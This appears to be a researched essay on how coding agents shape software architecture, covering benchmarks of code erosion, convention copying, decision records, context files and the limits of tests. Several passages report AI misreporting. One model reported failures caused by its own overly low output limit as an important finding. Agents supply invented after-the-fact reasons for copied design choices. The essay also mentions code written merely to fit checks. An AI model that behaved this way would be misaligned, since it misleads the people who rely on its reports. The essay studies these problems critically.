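Most tests of coding agents stop after one task, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, with 196 stages in total, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add two more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and then another three languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage.

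At each stage the agent receives its earlier code and a new description of what the program must do. It has no record of the conversation in which it wrote that code, never sees the tests, and gets no instructions on how to organise the program.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. The first, *structural erosion*, occurs when an agent keeps adding special cases to functions that are already complicated. The measure starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function gets a weight:

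weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a booking program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones weigh 2 × √25 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is therefore 200 out of 300, or 67%.

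The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as naming a value that the program uses only once.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. No model completed any problem without failing a test. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so a single early mistake can count against the agent several times. GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the stages.

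Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby programs to major frameworks. They then tried two prompts that might help agents do better, one that listed bad habits to avoid and one that made the agent write a plan first.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 34% | 19% | – |
| All agents, average | 68% | 44% | – |
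| GPT 5.5, ordinary prompt | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5, list of bad habits | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5, plan first | 29% | 25% | 8.2% |

When given the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project and almost as concise, so agents can evidently write tidier code than they usually do. But although the prompts made the initial code better, it generally still got worse as work continued. Only GPT 5.4 with the list finished with better code than it started with. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer stages with either prompt, so a team that asked for tidy code might get more bugs.

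The agent had no separate session for reorganising the program under either prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would reverse the decline. OpenAI's Codex team has agents do this kind of cleanup regularly.

Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, compared with 77% for the agents. This comparison has weaknesses too. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that agents' code erodes five times as fast as people's, but they compare a stage, which adds whole features, with a commit, which may change a few lines. Nobody had human programmers attempt the 36 problems. Some of the decline may come from the problems, which the researchers chose to strain early design decisions.

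The newest models in the experiment were GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Their performance is hard to predict because erosion fell among OpenAI's models, from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT 5.5, but rose among Anthropic's, from 70% for Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7. *AI-Generated Smells* (2026) reports that more capable models write more bloated code, with parts that depend more heavily on one another, though OpenAI's results suggest that this isn't inevitable.

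### What happened in real projects

In a benchmark the agent works alone, whereas most real projects have people who can step in. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. After adoption, automated checks gave about 30% more warnings, and the code became about 42% more complex, even after the researchers allowed for the size of each project. A further analysis suggests that these problems helped slow the projects down after an early gain in speed.

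The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025. The study therefore mostly covers early tools.

In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) studied the connections between parts of a program rather than the code inside them. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that had started using agents, most often Claude Code, with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agents when selected. They used a tool to count four kinds of architectural flaw, including loops and hubs. In a loop, two or more parts depend on each other, so developers can't change one without considering the rest. A hub uses many other parts and is used by many others, so a mistake in it can spread widely.

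In the six months after adoption, the projects with agents grew by 12.8% relative to the others, but the number of flaws rose by only an estimated 1.1%, with a margin of error from about -8% to +11%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading the resulting 6.7% fall in flaws per thousand lines as an improvement, because the agents had added code without removing flaws.

They suggest that both studies could be right if agents write convoluted code inside each part but respect the boundaries between parts. They haven't tested this explanation, and the two studies cover different programming languages and periods. If it is correct, it supports having people decide the architecture and agents write the code.

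However, the Java projects that adopted agents were about six years old on average, so their main structure was already in place. An agent building the clinics' booking system from nothing would have no such structure to follow. The tool also measures only which parts depend on which, so it would give a tidy design a perfect score even if the design were wrong for the clinics, for example because appointments didn't reserve rooms.

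### Choosing what suits the people who will use it

Deciding what an appointment should reserve takes judgement about how the clinics work, and recent models seem weaker at judgement than at coding. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded them against the standards the group applies to its staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, including coding, than on open-ended work.

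One failure involved a design choice GPT-6 Astra made while running a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. An agent making the same kind of mistake at the clinics might set a very short time limit for the booking form, then report that many patients lose interest halfway through.

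In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. Good design often requires rejecting the first workable idea, so these habits would be a handicap.

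This evidence is indirect, because general research differs from software architecture. The limits of what agents can do are also changing. Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the group now partly automates that step.

### How one choice becomes a pattern

An agent's first choice would matter less if later agents reconsidered it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 5,625 runs with four agents. The newest used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In the main experiment, each agent had to add a feature to a small program for managing tasks and projects. The agent could choose between two designs that would both pass the tests. For example, the program could return a task's identifier as a number, 1, or as text, "1".

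When the researchers removed all the similar code, the four agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. They usually chose the most direct option, such as returning the identifier exactly as the database stored it. The researchers then put back six features, all using the opposite design, and the agents followed that design in 359 of 360 runs.

In this part of the experiment, the prompt told agents to follow the conventions in the code, as many projects tell their contributors, so the result partly measures whether agents follow instructions. The prompt didn't specify which convention to follow when the code contained two, and the agents' choice depended mainly on where each one appeared in the code. Three of the existing features dealt with tasks and three with projects, and the new feature dealt with tasks.

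| Where the less usual design appeared | Runs in which agents copied it |
|---|---|
| One of the three task features | 21% |
| Two of the three task features | 49% |
| All three task features | 96% |
| All three project features, but no task features | 4% |

Which files contained an example could matter as much as how many did. GPT-6 Sol never returned identifiers as text when the features for creating and updating tasks did so, but it did in all 15 runs when the features for updating and listing tasks did. Zhu and colleagues don't know why the listing feature had so much influence.

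These results explain how a convention can arise without anyone choosing it. The first agent at the clinics might treat appointment numbers as ordinary whole numbers because that is the most direct solution. The second agent finds that example nearby and may copy it. Once three examples agree, the next agent will almost certainly do the same, and a person reading the code will probably assume the team had a reason for it.

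Agents also copy good patterns, which may be why the Java projects kept their structure as their code grew. But agents rarely carry a pattern from one part of a program to another. When only the project features used the less usual design, agents copied it in 13 of 1,079 runs. A team that fixes a bad pattern in the booking code can't expect agents to fix it in the reminder service too.

Agents are easy to redirect once somebody knows what to tell them. In a further test, all six existing features used one design, and the researchers wanted agents to use the other. Agents never did so without guidance. They used it in 38 of 60 runs when given example code, and in 59 of 60 when given a written rule. The rule named the design and gave it priority over the existing code. Without that statement of priority, agents seem to weigh an example against all the others in the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6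 followed the written rule every time, but in all 15 runs with an example that returned the identifier as text, it ignored the example.

The rule worked just as well in a context file. In four real open-source projects, it raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. But somebody has to notice the choice before they can write a rule about it, and the rule doesn't repair the code that agents have already written. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found that existing code broke 18% of the dependency rules in context files on the day the teams wrote them, and nearly all of these rules stayed broken.

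### Forty-two places to change

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the copies can accumulate. Suppose three engineers at the clinics direct agents, and each merges 3.5 changes a day, for a total of 10.5. A fifth of these changes handle appointment numbers and copy the first agent's format. After 20 working days, the format appears in:

10.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 42 places

The clinics then take over a practice that uses appointment numbers like "N-0417", which the system can't store. A team that merged only two changes a day would have made eight copies by then. The faster pace is plausible, since OpenAI's Codex team averaged roughly 14 merged pull requests per working day.

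The total depends on design as well as speed. If the first agent had put everything about the format in one shared function, and later agents had used it, the team might have only one place to change instead of 42. The first version would have looked almost the same to the clinic manager. The team can't rely on agents to share code this way unprompted, since duplication in *SlopCodeBench* nearly doubled as the problems progressed.

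### What cheap rewriting can fix

Forty-two changes used to take a programmer several tedious days. An agent can find the places, edit them and run the tests while the programmer does something else. Agents can also make much larger changes. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a test in which AI models rebuild entire programs without access to the original code. If a team can replace a program's internals this easily, it has less reason to worry about getting them right the first time.

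*The Phoenix Architecture* (2026) suggests that much of what programmers called architecture seemed fundamental only because code was slow to change. A decision that once took months to reverse may no longer seem fundamental if reversing it takes an afternoon. But the essay concludes that architecture becomes more important when code is quick to change, because the decisions that still matter are easier to see.

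The costs in *SlopCodeBench* support part of this argument. Adding to a program became 2.2 times as expensive between the first stage and the last, but GPT 5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per stage, far less than an hour of a programmer's time. The falling success rate is more worrying. Agents passed the tests of basic functions at 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of final ones, although the later stages may also have been harder.

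Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, also takes people's time. If a person spends five minutes checking each of the 42 places, the review takes three and a half hours. Automated tests can shorten the review if they cover appointment numbers well. After a large reorganisation, engineers have to relearn where things are in the code.

Stopping halfway is risky. If the team changes 30 places and leaves 12, agents will find examples of both formats, and the experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents could follow either one depending on where they are working. The team should write down the new rule before the clean-up starts, so that agents don't add more copies of the old format while others are removing them.

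### What it can't fix

Rewriting code cannot recover information that the system never kept. Suppose a clinic's old appointments had numbers such as "0417", and the first agent stored them as whole numbers. The database now contains 417, and no agent can tell whether the original was "417" or "0417". The loss is greater if appointments never recorded a room. An agent could add a room field in an afternoon, but it couldn't work out which rooms the doctors used over the past two years. If the information does exist, an agent can help convert it, but a mistake can damage thousands of records at once.

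Other organisations may also depend on the old choice. A local hospital might read the clinics' appointments through an interface that is specified to return whole numbers. The clinics' agents can't edit the hospital's software, and the hospital has to test and approve any change on its own schedule. Until it does, the clinics must keep the old interface running alongside the new one. The hospital's agents may write their part quickly, but that doesn't make the clinics' request a higher priority for the hospital.

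People adapt to software too. Receptionists who have typed appointment numbers on a numeric keypad for two years will be slower with letters. Patients reading their numbers over the phone may say "M" when the screen shows "N", and some will still have the old numbers in their emails. Even a perfect replacement program wouldn't prevent these problems, because people would still have to change what they do.

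A decision therefore becomes harder to reverse as it spreads beyond the code. Appointment numbers probably become harder to change once the first real patient books. Before then, the clinics could delete the whole program and start again without anyone outside the team noticing.

### Leaving a decision to an agent, or leaving it for later

"Deferring" a decision can have two nearly opposite meanings. If a team defers to an agent on the format of appointment numbers, the agent decides today, perhaps within minutes. If the team postpones the decision instead, the code has to keep both options open.

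A team can easily do the first while believing it has done the second, because an agent usually fills any gap in a request.

Postponing a decision therefore takes deliberate effort. The clinics could tell agents to treat an appointment number as a label and to let only one part of the program work with its internal format. This rule would keep 42 pieces of code from depending on the format while leaving the format itself undecided.

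The team can't do this for everything, so somebody has to decide which options are worth keeping open. Code that allows for every possible future also becomes bloated, and the list of bad habits that *SlopCodeBench* told agents to avoid includes over-engineering. At the clinics, the manager may be the only person who knows about the talks with the other practice, so an agent would have no reason to expect letters in an appointment number.

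Long before coding agents, advocates of lean software development advised teams to delay decisions until the "last responsible moment", after which waiting would rule out a good option. Teams usually learn more about what they need as a project goes on, so later decisions are likely to be better. Based on his experience at OpenAI, Lopopolo thinks teams working with agents need a firm architecture from the start, which seems to conflict with this advice.

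The two pieces of advice conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's rules fixed which parts of the product could depend on which, but left many choices inside those parts open. Firm boundaries can make it easier to postpone other decisions, because a later change can spread to fewer parts of the code. It is harder to decide where the boundaries should go, since a team exploring a new idea may not yet know what the main parts are, and early rules could lock in a bad guess. OpenAI's evidence also comes from a single project.

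A choice that later code will copy, or that will soon affect stored records, needs attention earlier than it used to, because agents can build so much on top of it in a month. Choices hidden inside one part of a program can often wait longer than before, since an agent can easily replace that part.

Agents also make it easier to test a design decision before making it. The clinics could have an agent build two rough versions of the booking system, one in which an appointment reserves only a doctor and one in which it also reserves a room. The receptionists could try both for a morning with invented patients. The team could then throw both versions away and choose a design before any real appointments depend on it.

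## Which reasons must be written down, and by whom

Once the team has thrown away both rough versions and built the design it prefers, the code shows which design the team chose but not why. Two years later, an engineer or an agent may propose the rejected design again, and the team may have forgotten what was wrong with it. A written reason would help, but only if it is true, and agents make far more choices than anyone can document.

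### What a decision record contains

Many teams use a format that Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. As Stetsenko (2026) describes it in *Lore*, a record has a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. Teams often add the options they considered. Suppose the clinics have to choose between one appointment calendar for the whole group and a separate calendar for each clinic. Their record might look like this:

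| Part | What the clinics write |
|---|---|
| Title | One shared calendar for all four clinics |
| Status | Accepted on 9 March by the clinic manager and the lead programmer |
| Context | Three doctors work at more than one clinic. Receptionists book patients into any clinic. |
| Options | One shared calendar, or one calendar per clinic with a nightly job that copies appointments between them |
| Decision | One shared calendar. With separate ones, two clinics could book the same doctor for the same hour before the nightly copy ran. |
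| Consequences | If the calendar fails, no clinic can book. Every appointment must name its clinic. |
| Reconsider if | A clinic leaves the group, or the calendars could exchange bookings instantly |

This record takes perhaps ten minutes to write. The most useful part may be the reason for rejecting separate calendars. When the shared calendar fails and all four clinics stop taking bookings, separate calendars will look like an obvious improvement. An engineer who has read the record will know to ask about double-booked doctors first. The last row helps when the old objection no longer applies and the team can safely change its mind.

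### What people can recover from the code

An agent could work out much of this without a record. The code would show that one calendar holds every appointment and that each appointment names a clinic, and the agent could infer that a failure would affect all four clinics.

*AgenticAKM* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2026) tested how well agents write decision records from existing code. One agent summarises the repository and a second checks the summary. A third writes the records and a fourth checks them, with up to three rounds of correction at each stage. Thirteen people submitted 29 repositories they had worked on or knew well, then rated the records without knowing which system had written them. The agents' records scored 3.8 or 3.9 out of 5 for overall quality, depending on the model, compared with 3.3 for records from a single prompt.

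Participants also rated the records for relevance, coherence, completeness and conciseness. These ratings don't measure whether a stated reason is the real one, so a record could score well by giving a sensible reason that nobody on the team had considered.

*Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) examined individual code changes instead of whole repositories and found that the models often described the implementation but left out the reasons for the change. It proposes giving the models discussions and code reviews as well. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) takes a similar approach and links each summary to its source sentences so that people can check it. But these methods work only if someone wrote the reason down somewhere.

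Often nobody wrote down the reason for a change, even at companies that make coding agents. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) searched 496 pull requests and separate code changes, along with any related discussion, for the reasons behind changes to the standing instructions that four open-source agents send their models. Developers gave a reason for changing the instructions in only 48% of cases. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying software change, such as a new feature. In the rest, they gave no reason.

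A coding agent's built-in instructions can affect how many reasons end up in the code, since programmers often explain an odd-looking line in a comment beside it. Paixão and colleagues captured the instructions in 493 releases of Claude Code. In 186 of those releases, the model was told not to add any comments unless the user asked. Later releases tell it to match the amount of commenting in the existing code, which would probably keep comments scarce in a project that has few.

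At the clinics, an agent might notice from old appointments that three doctors move between sites, but it couldn't tell that this was the reason for the calendar decision. It would also find no trace of the nightly copying job, because nobody built it. Constraints from outside the software are just as hard to recover. If the clinics had promised a local hospital that it could see every appointment in one place, the only evidence might be in somebody's email.

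### Asking before the agent builds

A team can't record the reason for a choice it never noticed. In the conference-website example by Kasibatla and colleagues, the programmer approved a plan for single-blind review, which hides reviewers' names from authors, without noticing that he was choosing it over double-blind review, which also hides authors' names from reviewers.

Aporia, a code editor extension the researchers built, instead shows the programmer the question "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" He can read an argument for each answer and open the relevant code. The question reminds him that he also wants author identities hidden from reviewers, so he clicks "yes" and adds a comment asking for double-blind review.

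Aporia shows up to five questions at a time and keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can add decisions that the questions didn't cover. For each decision, an agent writes a set of tests with short, plain explanations. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, another agent writes the code and runs the tests. If the clinic manager answered "no" to "Can two patients hold the same slot?", a test might try to book one slot twice and check that the second attempt fails.

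Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia with Claude Code, using the same model in both. Each of the 14 participants, six of them professional engineers, spent 25 minutes with each tool and built a different feature with each. Participants then described how their features behaved, without looking at the code or the website, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code.

| Average result | Aporia | Claude Code |
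|---|---|---|
| Described behaviours that were wrong | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Behaviours in the code that participants didn't mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Self-rated mental demand | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Self-rated effort | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Self-rated frustration | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Only the difference in wrong beliefs is too large to attribute to chance. These errors can matter. For example, one participant wrote that people with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper itself.

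Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, but the ratio is approximate because the researchers divided people's messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand. Nine participants said Aporia had raised points they hadn't thought of. When using Claude Code, some didn't think about their design until the researchers asked them to describe it. Participants didn't report significantly more effort with Aporia, but a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

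Asking questions doesn't guarantee that people think about the answers. One participant admitted clicking "yes" to some questions without much thought. The same participant decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the website stored no such information. Others found some questions too obvious or too detailed. Most participants didn't always look at the tests, whichever tool they used. An agent can also fail to ask the most important question.

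Aporia handles only decisions that a test can check. The decision whether to make booking a separate service wouldn't fit easily, because it makes no difference to what a patient sees. Aporia also preserves choices better than reasons, because comments are optional and an agent writes the arguments beside each question. An engineer reading the clinics' Decision Bank might learn that a person had approved a five-minute hold, but not that the receptionists had asked for it.

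The experiment tested people's memory within minutes, so it doesn't show whether the list would help a new engineer a year later. It also can't separate the benefit of answering questions from that of having a list to look back at. But participants understood their software better even though they wrote neither the code nor a long document, which suggests that making the decisions may matter more than writing them up.

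### Who writes the record

People have known about decision records for years but still rarely keep them. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) identifies the main obstacles as the effort involved and uncertainty about what to record. The GADR system drafts records from meeting transcripts, so a team only has to discuss its decisions and review the drafts.

GADR first picks out possible decisions. It then checks the list for duplicates, omissions and trivial items, revises it, and writes a record for each remaining decision. It searches the web and a collection of records from other projects to fill out the explanations.

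Da Silva and Gama tried GADR on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Four senior architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions. GADR produced 17 records, which covered about 18 of the 23, since one record can cover several decisions. It missed some of the smaller decisions but also found some that the architects had left out.

Some records contained things nobody had said. One included a requirement that an online game support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, figures GADR had taken from another project's record. GADR also treated some tentative ideas as settled. If the clinics' head receptionist wondered aloud whether separate calendars would be simpler, GADR might record that the team had decided to use them.

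The students approved of most of the drafts, and in 51 of 55 ratings they agreed that the records were clear and complete. But a clear record can still contain an invented number, and someone who wasn't at the meeting would have no reason to doubt it. GADR also needs a meeting to work from, so it can't help with choices an agent makes alone during a task.

For those choices, Stetsenko proposes using commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change. Most of these notes describe what changed, which the code already shows. In Lore, Stetsenko's format, the agent adds labelled lines for constraints, rejected options, warnings and anything it didn't test. If the clinics had tried out several hold times, the message might be:

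```
Hold each slot for five minutes so patients can finish the form

Constraint: Patients using screen readers need more time
Rejected: Two minutes | some patients ran out of time in the trial
Rejected: Ten minutes | too many slots blocked on Monday mornings
Directive: Ask the receptionists before changing this
Not-tested: Patients who open the page on two devices
```

A message like this stays attached to the change it explains, while a separate document can stop matching the code. But people don't normally edit old messages, so a message can go out of date when circumstances outside the code change. If the clinics later move to a faster form, the reason for rejecting two minutes may no longer hold, and an agent would have to find the newer message that replaced it. Stetsenko suggests a command for finding constraints that may be out of date, and accepts that separate records are better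 for decisions that affect many parts of a system.

Lore is still a proposal. Stetsenko describes a possible experiment in which two teams would work on the same project for six months and only one would use Lore, but reports no results.

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) records an agent's assumptions and the alternatives to them while the agent writes the code, because there are too many routine choices for people to document by hand. A team could use these records to see where the agent had guessed, but someone would still have to pick out the guesses that mattered.

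Teams also disagree about who may write the rules that agents follow. One focus-group participant described rules that only people may edit, while OpenAI's team let Codex write the first version and log its own decisions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of context files, found that 36% of projects' instructions had at least one later edit with a sign of AI authorship. A person may have approved those edits, so the figure doesn't show who made the decision.

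If an agent misdescribes an old decision, the mistake can do more harm in a context file than in a log, because later agents will read the context file as instructions at the start of every task. A mistaken log entry misleads only whoever happens to read it. A team could reasonably let agents keep the log while requiring a person to approve every new rule in the context file.

### Whether written guidance helps agents

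Agents often work faster with a context file. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex repeat 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text Codex produced fell 17%. The researchers inspected 50 of the results to check that Codex had made a serious attempt, but didn't test whether the changes were correct.

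Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did test correctness in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* and found no clear benefit from context files. They gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had supplied context files, and another 300 tasks from projects without any. On the first set, developers' files raised the success rate by about 2% and AI-written files lowered it by about 2%. Either change could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. AI-written files raised costs by more than 20%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

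The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used a tool for managing Python packages 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. But general descriptions of the codebase didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out AI-written context files for now, and limiting human-written ones to instructions that agents can't find in a project's ordinary documentation.

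*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude completed 53% of its tasks without the context file and 56% with it, while GPT-5.5 completed 59% without it and 57% with it. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had enough information but made a mistake in the code or chose the wrong approach. The study used only 17 tasks, so it could have missed even a large effect.

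One project's file included a warning that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes to run. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. Only a few tasks were tested, but the result suggests that a short warning about something an agent can't easily see in the code may be more useful than a description of the folders.

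These experiments provide little evidence about whether written reasons help. Gloaguen and colleagues gave every agent a detailed description of the expected behaviour, so the task already contained much of the intent. A context file could add far more to a request like the clinic manager's. Passing a test also doesn't show that a change suits the rest of the system.

In Canedo's (2026) *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, six models each built a small task-management system from five versions of the same specification, written as ordinary prose, diagrams or more formal descriptions. Each combination ran three times, for 90 runs. One of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all the results out of ten, including its own.

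The specification's format hardly mattered for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores differed by only 0.17 points between formats, compared with 2.42 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the required web routes when it worked from prose, but all of them when the specification included definitions in a programming language. A team that uses a strong model can therefore probably choose the format its people find easiest to read.

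Canedo also ran Claude three times with a list of features and no guidance on architecture. Claude still built every route and a working demonstration, but the average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. The score partly measured how closely the code followed an architecture that Claude hadn't seen in these runs. The experiment shows that a team must write down the architecture it wants, but not that this architecture is better than the one an agent would choose.

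Every version of the specification included the reasons for three main decisions, so Canedo couldn't measure whether those reasons helped. None of the other experiments gave agents the same rule with and without its reason. There is better evidence that explicit rules change what agents do, especially when a rule states that it overrides the existing code.

### When the guidance is wrong

A rule can mislead an agent if it describes software that doesn't exist yet. In their November 2026 check of context files, Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the references that code changes made outdated, usually in the same change. Most of the others stayed wrong for weeks or months.

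Rules about which parts of a program may depend on which were less reliable, since existing code already broke 18% of them when they were written. In 26 of these 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. One project's rule against using a certain library in business code had 107 exceptions on the day it was written. Some teams were evidently describing the architecture they wanted, which is a form of intent debt if they don't mark the rule as a goal.

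A human newcomer who found 107 exceptions to the rule would probably ask a colleague about them, while an agent might either follow the rule or copy the existing code. A short explanation would help both. A note such as "Don't use this library in new code; we are replacing it, and old code may keep it until June" covers both old and new code, and gives the team a date for checking whether the rule is still needed.

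People seem to have written most of these misleading rules, since 24 of the 33 came from changes with no sign of an agent. Context files that began with an agent's help were also about as accurate about files and folders as the others. Guidance can be wrong even when a person writes it, and a program can check some kinds of statement more reliably than a person or an agent can.

### How much to write

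When teams write down too little, agents and newcomers have to guess. In the census of context files, 74% of the instructions gave no reason, and only 11% of projects mentioned an incident or other evidence for a rule. Many instructions, such as the command for running the tests, don't need one. Reasons matter more when a rule has exceptions. If an agent knows that a time limit exists to stop broken requests from hanging, it is more likely to see that the nightly backup shouldn't have the same limit.

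Teams that write too much create documents that nobody reads or updates. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that four in ten instruction files have a single recorded change, and that most edits to the others add text instead of removing it. The census found more upkeep, with developers or agents editing 82% of projects' instructions after creating them, but an edited file can still contain rules that no longer apply.

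Length is a bigger problem for people than for agents. Gloaguen and colleagues found that longer context files didn't make agents noticeably less successful. Aporia's users often skipped the tests but kept returning to the short list of decisions.

Suppose the clinics' three engineers merge 10.5 changes a day and agents write a set of reasons for every change. After 20 working days there are 210 sets, and an engineer who spends three minutes checking each one needs:

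210 × 3 minutes = 630 minutes, or 10.5 hours

If only five of those changes involve critical decisions, the team could write full records for them in under an hour, at ten minutes each. Agents could still explain the other 205 in commit messages, which take little effort to write and which nobody has to read until something breaks.

How critical a decision is gives a good guide to whether it deserves a full record, but the team should also ask whether a later engineer could work out the reason from the code. The choice of a shared calendar needs a record. The calendar's column names would be tedious to change, but they hardly need explaining. A strange rule that keeps Friday afternoons free takes one line of code and is easy to remove, but it still needs a sentence of explanation because an agent could mistake it for a bug.

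### Reasons invented afterwards

An agent can nearly always produce a reason when asked. If an engineer asks why an appointment slot stays reserved for five minutes, the agent might answer that five minutes balances convenience for patients against the number of blocked slots. The same answer would sound just as sensible for four minutes or eight. If the agent puts it in a decision record, the next engineer may mistake a guess for a carefully considered decision.

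Some tools produce explanations this way. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* describes one in which a model receives a problem and the decision already made, then generates reasoning for that decision. This can help a team understand its options, but it can't reveal what the original decision-maker was thinking.

Stetsenko argues that agents should write reasons as they make each change, while they still have the context. This should prevent some errors. An agent can accurately report that it tried one approach and a test failed, because its record of the task contains both. Its explanation of why it chose one workable design over another may be less reliable. Agents often copy whichever design they find in nearby code, and an agent that did so might still write that it chose text over numbers "for flexibility".

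People invent reasons too. A programmer who chose a database because it was familiar may record a more impressive reason. But the clinics' staff can supply facts that an agent has no access to, such as what the receptionists said after a trial or which practice the group hopes to take over. Someone who made a decision can also answer questions about it while they still work there and remember it.

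The person who knows the reason doesn't have to write the whole record. At the clinics, an agent could draft everything about the shared calendar that it can confirm from the code, and the manager could add one sentence about the three doctors who move between sites. The record needs to include the source of each reason so that readers know how far to trust it. With a note such as "The receptionists asked for five minutes after the March trial", a later engineer knows whom to ask. "The agent chose five minutes and nobody has reviewed it" is also worth recording, because the engineer then knows that no hidden agreement prevents changing it.

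## Whether tests and automated review can replace a person who understands the system

An engineer who learns that nobody ever agreed on the five-minute limit can change it to ten and run the clinics' tests. If the tests all pass, the new version can go live, even if the engineer has never read the code that holds the slots. Whether that is safe depends on which mistakes the tests would have caught.

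Tests are the weakest of several automated checks that can take over some of a human reader's work.

| Check | A fault it could catch | A fault it could miss | Who decides what it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | A cancelled slot doesn't reappear | Two patients book in the same second, and no test tries this | Whoever writes the tests, often the coding agent |
| Hidden scenarios | A booking appears on the page but never reaches the patient records | A situation that no scenario includes | Whoever chooses the scenarios, and the model that judges the runs |
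| Architecture rules | The booking page reads the patient database directly | Booking should never have been a separate service | Whoever writes the rules |
| Review by another agent | The code counts in seconds where it should count in minutes | The code breaks a rule that only the receptionists know | The reviewing model, within its instructions |
| Formal proof | Some rare sequence of clicks gives two patients one slot | The clinics wanted to overbook on purpose | Whoever writes the formal specification |

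### Tests and hidden scenarios

A test runs the code on one example and compares the result with the expected one, so a set of tests covers only the examples that somebody thought of. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 reported problems from open-source projects, and 85.0% of its fixes passed the benchmark's tests. AI auditors then tried to write new tests that Claude's fix would fail and the project's own fix would pass. Only 58.2% of the 500 fixes passed both the original tests and this audit. Almost a third of the fixes that had passed the original tests therefore behaved differently from the project's own fix in at least one case.

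Some of those differences may be harmless, because a bug report can leave open what should happen in an unusual case. But Claude had never seen the benchmark's tests, so hiding tests from an agent doesn't make them complete. StrongDM's hidden scenarios make it harder for an agent to write code that merely fits the check, but they too cover only the situations that somebody described.

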